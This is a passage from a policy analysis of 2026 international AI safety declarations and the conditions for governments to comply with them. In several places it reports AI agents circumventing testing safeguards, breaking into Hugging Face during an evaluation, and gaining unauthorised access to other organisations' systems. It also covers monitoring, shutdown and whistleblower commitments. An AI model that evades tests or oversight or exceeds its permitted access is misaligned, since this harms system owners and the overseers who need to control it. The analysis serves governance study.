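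Campaigners might not have to wait for a new body. The Council's rules list a state's voluntary pledges among the standards for its review, along with the Charter and the treaties the state has ratified. At another state's next review, a government could therefore ask how that state's police use of AI fits with paragraph 5 of the American-led resolution. A question about testing frontier models would be harder to raise, because the government would have to base it on a human right that untested models threaten.

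### Guterres's call from Barbados

In autumn 2026 the UN's leadership asked for more than the Dialogue had produced. At the Assembly's high-level week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown.

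Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own news report, lists what the framework should contain, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he urged governments to develop it within a year. A deadline would help critics, as it did with the companies' commitments in Seoul, but no government has accepted this one, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

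The next day he told the Security Council that governments must use the Panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks. He also wanted accountability to extend to the companies that build the systems. These remarks are much more specific than the Geneva summary, but the independent oversight he described is mainly of AI models and their makers, not governments.

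The Bridgetown summit's text suggests that negotiations between governments may weaken such proposals. Xinhua reports that the summit's Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley was more demanding in conversation. She agreed that Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted it to be a condition of the sale.

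### Developing countries have a text and a grievance

The answer to the first of the four questions is no for the United States and China, which led the resolutions. Each wanted its own text, and neither was trying to quiet a critic. The richer countries' acceptance of the passages on capacity-building looks more like a tactical concession. Developing countries, a large bloc whose votes matter, had been demanding help for years, and wealthy governments answered with wording that specified no amount of money and no deadline. Unlike the governments at Bletchley, the wealthy governments made their promise to people with a grievance who were already organised to press it.

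So far the Group of 77 has pressed its demands without accusing any country of failing to do what the 2024 resolutions encouraged, including in February 2026, when it again called for technology transfer and affordable finance. Such a charge would have been weak, since governments can always say that they have encouraged something or that the terms were not agreeable. Fu's criticism of the Treasury's investment rule, on the day the Assembly called for a non-discriminatory business environment, comes closer to using a resolution against a state that had accepted it. With that possible exception, the answer to the second question is provisionally no.

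No government appears to have used the language of any of the three resolutions to defend its conduct. When the United States objected to the Panel, it denied that the UN had a legitimate role in governing AI, which counts as dismissing the norm under the third question. The resolutions also can't be credited with any change in conduct. The Treasury went ahead with its investment rule. Washington sent an adviser to Geneva five months after voting against the Panel, but a government that wanted to stop a forum from regulating AI would also have reason to attend.

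## The Call for Control and the Paris Call, September and November 2026

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 avoided the words "safety" and "risk". In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In September, leaders of 20 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, and in November a smaller group of governments joined AI companies in signing a text that names loss of control as a danger. Governments may have been building on their earlier declarations, or the break-in may have frightened them into raising dangers that the last two summits had left out.

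### Twenty countries ask for mandatory testing

By mid-September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was phoning other leaders about AI. He told the news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). The week before, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had publicly warned about how fast AI was advancing.

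On 21 September Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They write that they have recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They do not name OpenAI or Hugging Face, but the description fits the July break-in closely.

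They ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when models cross capability thresholds. Someone would first have to set those thresholds. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to make progress on this by early 2025.

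"Mandatory" is much stronger than anything in the New Delhi declaration. But the leaders addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies, and a company can make testing mandatory only for itself. No leader promised a law. A member of parliament in Oslo or Canberra could still embarrass the prime minister by asking why someone who wants mandatory testing has not proposed a bill to require it.

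Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the count had risen to 21 countries a day later, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI himself.

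### The Security Council hears from the companies

The appeal opened a busy week at the United Nations. The same day, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). On 22 September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September, the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security, and invited Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to brief it.

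Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what each of them asked for. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding systems for states to verify one another's commitments.

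Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the victim in July, told the Council that the attack showed the need for stronger global standards on disclosing incidents. He suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He also warned against science-fiction imagery and said fear should not drive decisions about the technology.

According to Xinhua, Altman told the Council that a company should not build a system until it has strong evidence that it can align and monitor the system and keep it safe. That goes further than OpenAI's written promise in Seoul to stop "in the extreme" if it could not keep a model's risks below a threshold that OpenAI itself had set.

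### Who signed the Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron did not sign the appeal in September. On 9 November he hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. They produced a declaration that the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Official lists of the signers disagree. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Newspapers used these figures. But according to a note on the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new signers, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026),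 dated 10 November, lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits Sakana AI.

The Dutch list is probably the better guide to who had signed by 10 November, because it is more recent and the Dutch wording matches the French host's. The Canadian copy lacks a reference to "verification" that the other two include. Japan's place on the Dutch list is doubtful, however. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 11 November that the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had not signed. Someone updating the list may have confused Japan with Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Downing Street's account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention a British signature, but it came out that same afternoon and Britain may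 have joined later. Six governments therefore certainly signed, and three more appear on one official list.

If Britain did sign, it took a different position from the United States. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025 partly because it contained too little on national security. The new text covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a British signature would be consistent with the reason ministers gave in 2025 and would weaken the suspicion that they were only following the Americans.

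Only five of the 20 countries behind the September appeal are on either list. The European Commission backed that appeal and the declarations at all four summits, but it is on neither list. Five of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments signed again: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Four civil society bodies also signed the text, including Bengio's organisation LawZero and SaferAI, whose researchers gave the companies' safety frameworks low scores in 2025. These bodies may be useful monitors because they know the subject and are hard to dismiss as hostile to the agreement.

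### Firm promises and hedged ones

The two texts ask for different things, and the November one is weaker where they overlap.

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Companies should adopt it, along with mandatory testing before release | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Serious incidents | Governments should share reports | Signers "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements |
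| International institution | UN members should explore creating one that can enable verification | Signers see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Capability thresholds | States should meet when models cross them | Not mentioned |
| Shutting models down | Not mentioned | Developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms |
| Evaluation results | Not mentioned | Signers agree to publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format |
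| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments commit to secure and confidential channels |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the Paris Call. In September leaders were mostly telling others what to do, whereas in November companies were making promises about their own conduct, which people word more carefully.

The promise on shutdowns is the clearest advance on Seoul. Developers now commit to having the means to stop a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". The July agents were taking part in an evaluation, so a promise limited to released products would not have covered them. The commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of open-weight models (models anyone can download) running on other people's machines. Developers only "acknowledge" the related risk that users will remove a model's safeguards. Hugging Face and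 Mistral, which both depend on open-weight models, would probably not have accepted a stronger commitment.

Publishing evaluation findings would give outsiders something to compare, which they lacked when Google delayed its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the companies will decide which findings are sensitive, and the signers say only what a planned public repository "could" contain.

The whistleblower clause matters most for governments. Policy makers promise confidential channels through which employees and others with reasonable grounds to worry about systemic risks can speak up without "legal or professional retaliation". Each government has to keep this promise in its own country, and anyone can check whether it has. The promise is therefore more like Australia's undertaking to create a safety institute than the joint work on thresholds, which no single government was responsible for finishing.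 An AI developer's employee who loses a job after reporting a danger would also be a much more sympathetic accuser than a think tank.

The strongest-sounding sentence in the Paris Call may have the least effect. The signers "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. Where an authority has done neither, there is nothing to comply with. Britain, for example, has no risk thresholds for frontier models, so the sentence would require little of a developer in London.

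The sentence on outside testing qualifies the commitment twice. Developers will support such testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing today could argue that this is its existing practice. Governments only recognise the need for clear laws on liability for large-scale damage. None of the commitments has a deadline.

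### What the critics asked for

Stanciuc's article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks teeth. The criticism is fair, because the Call sets no deadlines or shared risk limits.

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had already answered the leaders in September. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said that the situation "requires practical solutions". He said every country should license AI companies and require them to guarantee safety before development and again before release. Countries should also make the companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives in serious cases. He also called on every country to halt the most dangerous work, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI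 systems build better AI systems, and to bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from its market.

Four days later the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the Call for Control itself and argued for immediate pressure on companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement, which the leaders had not mentioned.

Aguirre's demands are far tougher than anything in either text, but they are new. Aguirre did not remind any of the leaders that ministers had planned in Seoul to identify risk thresholds, or that governments had promised at Bletchley to build risk-based policies at home. Aguirre had little need to so soon after the break-in, when it was easier to point at companies whose products were, in Aguirre's words, "escaping containment and committing crimes".

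### Old promises or new danger

The argument that earlier statements had a cumulative effect rests mainly on one paragraph of the Paris Call. The signers say several efforts "laid the groundwork" for cooperation, including the Seoul company commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for developers in 2023, and the Call for Control. They also give a role to the international network of testing institutes, which governments had agreed in Seoul to set up. Diplomats who had to produce a text seven weeks after the Call for Control could draw on an existing network and on language that companies had already accepted.

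But the signers cite Seoul to give credit and never ask whether companies kept the commitments they made there. Mistral signed in Paris although it had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. The paragraph mentions what companies promised in Seoul but omits the ministers' promises there and the summit statement that Macron himself had sponsored in February 2025.

The earlier texts fit this explanation even less well. If each declaration had strengthened the next, New Delhi should have gone further than Bletchley. Instead, governments stopped mentioning catastrophic harm after Seoul, and by February 2026 they no longer mentioned risk at all. They returned to it only after July. The change is clearest in France, where Macron hosted both Paris meetings, 21 months apart. The first produced a statement about access, jobs and sustainability, and the second produced one about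 cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

The governments that led in September had also made few earlier commitments, which suggests that past signatures were not what moved governments to act. Norway did not sign at Bletchley or Seoul, and Finland was covered there only through the EU's signature. Canada and the Netherlands are the only countries that signed at Bletchley and joined both the September appeal at its launch and the Paris Call, so no other country can have signed every declaration since 2023. The United States signed at both Bletchley and Seoul but joined neither initiative in 2026.

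The leaders themselves also cited the dangers of AI. Macron said that AI was advancing very fast and posed "real risks to our collective security". Takaichi told the Paris meeting that cutting-edge AI brought new security challenges, such as cyberattacks and loss of control (Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026)). Burnham, arguing for a new international agreement on 30 November, warned that systems might soon improve themselves. He also cited a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which AI tools had probably helped to carry out. His AI Security Institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). None of the three is on record as saying that a government had to sign because of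 something it had signed before.

Public explanations are imperfect evidence, because politicians can justify a policy more easily by citing danger than by citing consistency with an old communiqué. They also do not show that the break-in alone was responsible. It was alarming, but Støre spoke of warnings from inside the industry, and models had kept improving since New Delhi. The break-in probably mattered most because it showed that the warnings were about a real danger.

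New danger better explains why governments acted when they did. The earlier declarations affected what governments wrote, by supplying phrases and a network to work through. This wasn't entrapment, because nobody had to use a government's past statements to pressure it to join the talks.

### The four questions after eleven weeks

By early December 2026 the Call for Control was less than eleven weeks old and the Paris Call less than four, so most answers are provisional.

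For governments, the answer to the first question is no. Norway, Finland and France themselves pushed for the texts, and there is no sign that the other governments signed to quiet critics. OpenAI's signature looks more like a tactical concession. Its agents had broken into another company four months earlier, it faced critics it had reason to heed, and the text it signed had no deadline or penalty. But Altman had asked for incident reporting and common standards in September, and the Paris Call gave OpenAI much of what it had requested, so signing was not much of a concession.

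Nobody appears to have cited either text so far to accuse a signer of breaking it, so the third question doesn't arise yet. CeSIA criticised the Paris Call, but only for its wording.

Several signers have made plans and signed further agreements, but neither counts as a change in conduct. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that Norway's government was working on a new AI safety strategy by October. Norway also plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes in October and agreed to explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway signed a statement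 of intent on AI (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Britain's Budget also put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass a cyber security bill under which essential services must report serious attacks within 24 hours. Governments did less after earlier declarations, but the Prime Minister's Office justified these measures by the danger and the attack on the pensions department, and did not mention the Paris Call. The bill is also about defending hospitals and power companies, not testing models. Burnham still only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them his institute's help with independent evaluation.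 The answer to the fourth question is no for now.

Neither text sets a date for signers to report on what they have done. Burnham's G20 presidency in 2027 could provide an occasion for such reports, and his institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But the United States and China, both G20 members, signed neither text. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain cannot secure global guardrails without those two countries.

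## Whether the conditions for compliance hold in frontier AI

Australia's creation of a safety institute is perhaps the only case in which an AI declaration has clearly changed what a government does. The declarations may be too recent to have had more effect, or the conditions that helped human rights promises to work may be missing. The 2013 revision of the spiral model helps distinguish between these explanations because it describes how others can push a government from commitment to compliance and when they are likely to succeed.

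### Four ways to push

Risse and Börzel describe four mechanisms. Coercion leaves no real choice, as when a court enforces a law or, in extreme cases, another state uses force. Incentives leave the choice open but change its consequences, through sanctions or through rewards such as aid. Persuasion works by argument and, in their account, includes naming and shaming. Capacity-building provides institutions and training to governments that want to comply but can't. The 1999 version of the model left out capacity-building, on the assumption that violations were deliberate.

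Risse and Börzel think incentives matter more than coercion. When persuasion works, its effects last longer because it changes what people want, but Risse and Börzel find that argument alone hardly ever succeeds in international affairs.

Governments already use coercion and incentives on AI companies, but not to enforce safety declarations. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut down its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cut off every foreign user, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). The administration cited national security. In May the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

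Some of these incentives could work against safety. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company could therefore lose government contracts for repeatedly refusing uses it thinks are dangerous.

### Democracy and shame

The revision also sets out five scope conditions, circumstances that make compliance more or less likely, including regime type. Researchers disagree about which regimes respond to treaties, but Risse and Börzel expect shaming to work best in stable democracies, where officials and voters already believe a government should respect rights. Courts there can also enforce those rights. Sanctions may backfire in democracies because people there are likely to take them as an insult. Risse and Börzel expect the opposite in autocracies,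 with sanctions working better than shaming.

Only part of this reasoning applies to AI. Critics in democracies are free to speak. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Don Beyer, who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, criticised President Trump's June order on frontier models for what it still let companies release. But few democracies have any law on frontier AI for a court to enforce, whereas their courts and constitutions protect people from torture.

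An autocracy might also act on AI without pressure from critics. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, expects China to test models more before release and to tighten its rules on what companies may release. If it does, it will be because its leaders want to. Regime type may therefore predict whether critics can hold a government to its word better than it predicts whether that government will regulate AI.

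### Who can test a model

A government that does not control its police in remote provinces can't stop them from torturing people, whatever it has signed. Risse and Börzel call this limited statehood and find it in most developing countries. Many rich and well-run states have an equivalent problem with AI because they cannot evaluate a model, and so cannot tell whether it is dangerous or whether its developer is telling the truth.

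The United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier company.

France has capable engineers but does not always have access to the models. After the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest systems, President Macron asked for wider access to Mythos, arguing that Europe needed it to defend its energy, water and health networks (Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*). British officials told peers the same month that their institute had early access to both models. The American order suggests that a foreign institute may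 need the US government's consent as well as the developer's.

### States sign, companies act

Compliance is easiest when the people who make a promise must also keep it, and much harder when a state promises and companies or private citizens have to act. Control varies even within the state. A ministry can usually stop torture by soldiers more easily than torture by police, because soldiers answer to it through a clear chain of command while local authorities often run the police.

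Frontier AI is a hard case by this standard. Governments signed the declarations, but a few companies decide what to train and when to release it, so a government can keep its commitments only if it is willing to give those companies orders. The American record in 2026 shows that the US government can give such orders but prefers not to.

In May the White House had a draft order under which developers could volunteer their models for a 90-day review. Trump cancelled the signing and told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, Newsday reported. On 2 June he signed a weaker version that cut the review to 30 days. Politico called this the industry's latest victory (quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)).

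*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) instructs the director of the National Security Agency to decide how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind that decision are classified. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they pass the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The section explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered, although ministers in Seoul had named biological weapons among the gravest risks.

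The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join. So far the White House has been able to fill those gaps by asking developers to take part. In June it publicly urged Meta to accept the reviews that OpenAI, Google and others already had (Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Six weeks later Meta was among the companies that went to the White House and agreed to the finished framework.

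The administration then kept the framework secret, including which models it covers, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). On 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that month that it was still unpublished.

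On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a more public agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies accepted. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it independently, and a board committee should receive all the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

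The companies that signed the accord are the ones that must carry it out. Parts of it are easy to check, since a company either has such a committee or does not. But the accord creates no legal duties and says only that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", whereas the president's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

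### Leverage in the wrong hands

Risse and Börzel expect materially powerful states to resist outside pressure more easily than weak ones. They doubt that sanctions alone could get China or Russia to comply with human rights norms. Material power is extremely unequal in AI, where the United States and China have most of the top computing power and the American share is by far the larger.

France and Canada are much more exposed to outside pressure, but mostly from the United States, which is not using its power to make anyone keep the promises made at Bletchley. The spiral model depends on the assumption that those with leverage also support the norm.

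That could change. At the G7 summit in Évian in June, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models, under conditions of use and oversight that Washington would accept. If those conditions included a safety requirement, the partners would have a strong incentive to comply, because they badly want access. But the conditions discussed so far concern security and who can be trusted.

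### China looks for an audience

Social vulnerability depends on how much a government cares about its standing and on whether the people it wants to impress care about the norm. States trying to improve their standing are often the most vulnerable, and this describes China well on AI.

President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI must stay "always under human control" and that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control" (Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, believes this was Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group gives an explanation for the change that is close to the spiral model's. Lu argues that as Chinese systems approach the frontier, China's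 leaders have found that they can't credibly lead without engaging with concerns that other countries share. Lu is not sure that action will follow.

China has also been building an audience of its own. The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Its members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, but no Western country. It has a council and a secretariat, and India's World reports that it will work on capacity-building, technical standards and open-source AI. Eight more countries, from Vietnam to Togo, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November China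 ratified the agreement and counted 38 founding members (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

António Guterres attended the founding of the intergovernmental AI cooperation organization and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). His presence gave China some of the legitimacy it wanted. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees the new body as part of a contest between China and the United States to set the norms for AI.

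The organisation may make it harder to hold China to its words. Many of its members want training and technology, and Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, so they have little reason to ask their host awkward questions about how Chinese companies test their models. Kenya and South Africa may be more willing to ask, because their leaders also signed the Call for Control in September, which asks for mandatory testing. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies did poorly, and wants to see a broader range of members before believing that this one has traction.

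### Five countries compared

The table rates how far each condition favours compliance with promises on frontier AI. Canada is the example of a middle power. The ratings are judgements, and someone who weighed the same facts differently could change several of them by one step.

| | Regime type | Ability to test models | Control over developers | Material vulnerability | Social vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
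| United States | Strong: Congress, courts and campaigners can press the president | Strong: testing agreements with five developers | Medium: most leading developers are American, but the June order rules out licensing | Weak: nobody has comparable leverage over it | Weak: it denies that the UN should govern AI |
| China | Weak: campaigners cannot openly press the leadership | Medium: a state academy works on evaluation, but demands on the underlying models are modest | Medium: the state can give companies orders, but not people who have downloaded open models | Weak: sanctions alone are unlikely to move it | Medium: it wants to lead, but has a friendly forum |
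| Britain | Strong: members of both houses question ministers about AI promises | Strong: its institute has tested more than 30 models, though only by consent | Weak: most leading developers are based abroad, and it has no AI bill | Medium: it needs Washington, which is not pressing for safety | Strong: it claims a leading role on the strength of Bletchley |
| France | Strong: it has free critics and independent courts | Medium: it has the skills, but had to ask for access to Mythos | Medium: Mistral is French and EU law applies, but most developers are American | Medium: it needs American models and chips, with the same limit as Britain | Medium: it values its standing as a host, but changed its priorities between meetings |
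| Canada | Strong: it has free critics and independent courts | Medium: it has an institute and may run joint evaluations with Britain | Weak: Cohere is Canadian, but the leading developers are not | Medium: it supports an American-led coalition, with the same limit as Britain | Strong: it relies on coalitions and joined both initiatives of autumn 2026 |

Critics have the best chance of holding Britain and Canada to their promises, but those two governments control few of the AI systems the promises cover. The United States and China control most of them and are the least exposed to pressure from abroad. If the American government changes course, it will probably be because of domestic pressure.

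### Innovation and sovereignty as answers

The 2013 revision corrects the 1999 model's assumption that social pressure flows only from governments that follow a norm to those that break it. A powerful government can answer its critics with a rival argument, and if enough people accept the argument, criticism no longer puts pressure on the government. The "Asian values" debate was one example. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration argued that the ban on torture did not apply universally, and for a time enough people accepted this to blunt the criticism. Risse and Börzel stress that the effort to weaken the ban came from the top of the government rather than from the armed forces.

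Innovation now has a similar role in American policy. In his June order, Trump attributes the country's lead partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation" with heavy regulation. Other governments find this at least acceptable. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 of them joined the United States later that month in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

China relies more on sovereignty. When it proposed the new organisation in 2025, it stressed that each member could develop AI according to its own circumstances (Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*). In Shanghai, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase presumably aimed at American controls on chips and models. American officials also invoke sovereignty when they want to keep the UN out.

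These arguments are harder to defeat than the Bush administration's argument about torture. The administration had to claim an exception to a prohibition that the United States had long professed, whereas a government that invokes innovation or national circumstances is citing something the AI declarations already endorse. The Bletchley signers allowed for different national policies, and the New Delhi signers promised to respect sovereignty. The reluctant Europeans whom Schimmelfennig describes tried the same tactic when they appealed to another principle of their own community.

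The incidents of 2026 have nevertheless weakened the innovation argument. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, sat beside Trump at the September signing and said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Xi wants early-warning and emergency response systems. Neither government now argues that frontier models need no safeguards, but both resist letting outsiders decide what those safeguards should be. This narrower position gives critics more statements to quote against them.

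### What human rights campaigners had

Even where the scope conditions hold, the comparison with human rights is weak in places. Campaigners against torture could name the prisoners, but the catastrophe that worried the Bletchley signers has not happened, so it has no victims to name. People it might harm in future cannot organize as Soviet dissidents did in Moscow.

There are some victims already. Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council about the July attack, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Companies with breached servers will not stir the public as Yuri Orlov did, but insiders might. On the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The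 people who gave those warnings would be credible accusers, and the Paris Call's promise to protect whistleblowers was meant for people like them.

AI also lacks an agreed norm. Every state has ratified at least one human rights treaty, as Risse and Ropp point out, and governments accept that the most basic rights bind them regardless of which treaties they have signed. No such agreement exists on how dangerous a model may be or on who decides. However, a narrow norm may be enough to start with. Nobody defends AI systems that break into other people's computers, and six leading companies have now said that their systems must not do this. Lu sees AI safety as a rare subject on which the US and Chinese governments may come to want the same thing. But Arcesati warns that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, so the two governments could agree on the word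 and mean different things.

Outsiders also often can't see violations. For example, they can't tell whether a company has broken a framework that the White House will not publish. Torture was hidden too, but monitors learned to find it. Some AI failures are obvious, as when Google released a model without a safety report, and intrusions tend to come out because somebody owns the system that was attacked. The problem Fariss found in the torture reports will then recur, because a company that looks hard for incidents and discloses them will seem worse than one that does neither.

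The most serious problem may be that AI could change greatly before governments comply. The Soviet Union became more repressive for most of the ten years after Helsinki. Britain gave up its cluster munitions only fifteen months after the Oslo declaration. But if the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle keeps doubling at the rate the UN's scientific panel reported, agents will handle tasks roughly four to thirteen times as long after fifteen months. Even a campaign as quick as the one against cluster munitions would therefore have to deal with very different AI systems by the time it ended.

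The most hopeful reply to all four problems is that very few companies need to comply. Torture is hard to stop partly because thousands of police stations have to change, whereas the September accord needed six signatures. Companies may also be more vulnerable to pressure than great powers. Shell was rich enough to ignore most governments, but it lost a good deal of revenue when campaigners organised consumer boycotts over its conduct in Nigeria. AI developers depend on customers, staff and investors, and what they tell investors can have legal consequences. Critics could also quote the companies' own statements back to them, such as the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's leaked prospectus, or Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

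Investors have not yet been very demanding. In the week of the report about ignored warnings, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The small number of companies also helps compliance only while they keep control of their models. Anyone can download and run the leading Chinese open models, and in Shanghai Xi repeated China's support for open source. Once a model is released this way, compliance depends on everyone who runs it.

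## Many weak signatures or a few strong commitments

Campaigners for safer AI have limited time and few ministers on their side. They can ask as many governments as possible to sign something mild, or press a few for a promise that would require them to give something up. Economists and political scientists have debated this choice since the 1990s, mostly for agreements on trade, arms control and pollution.

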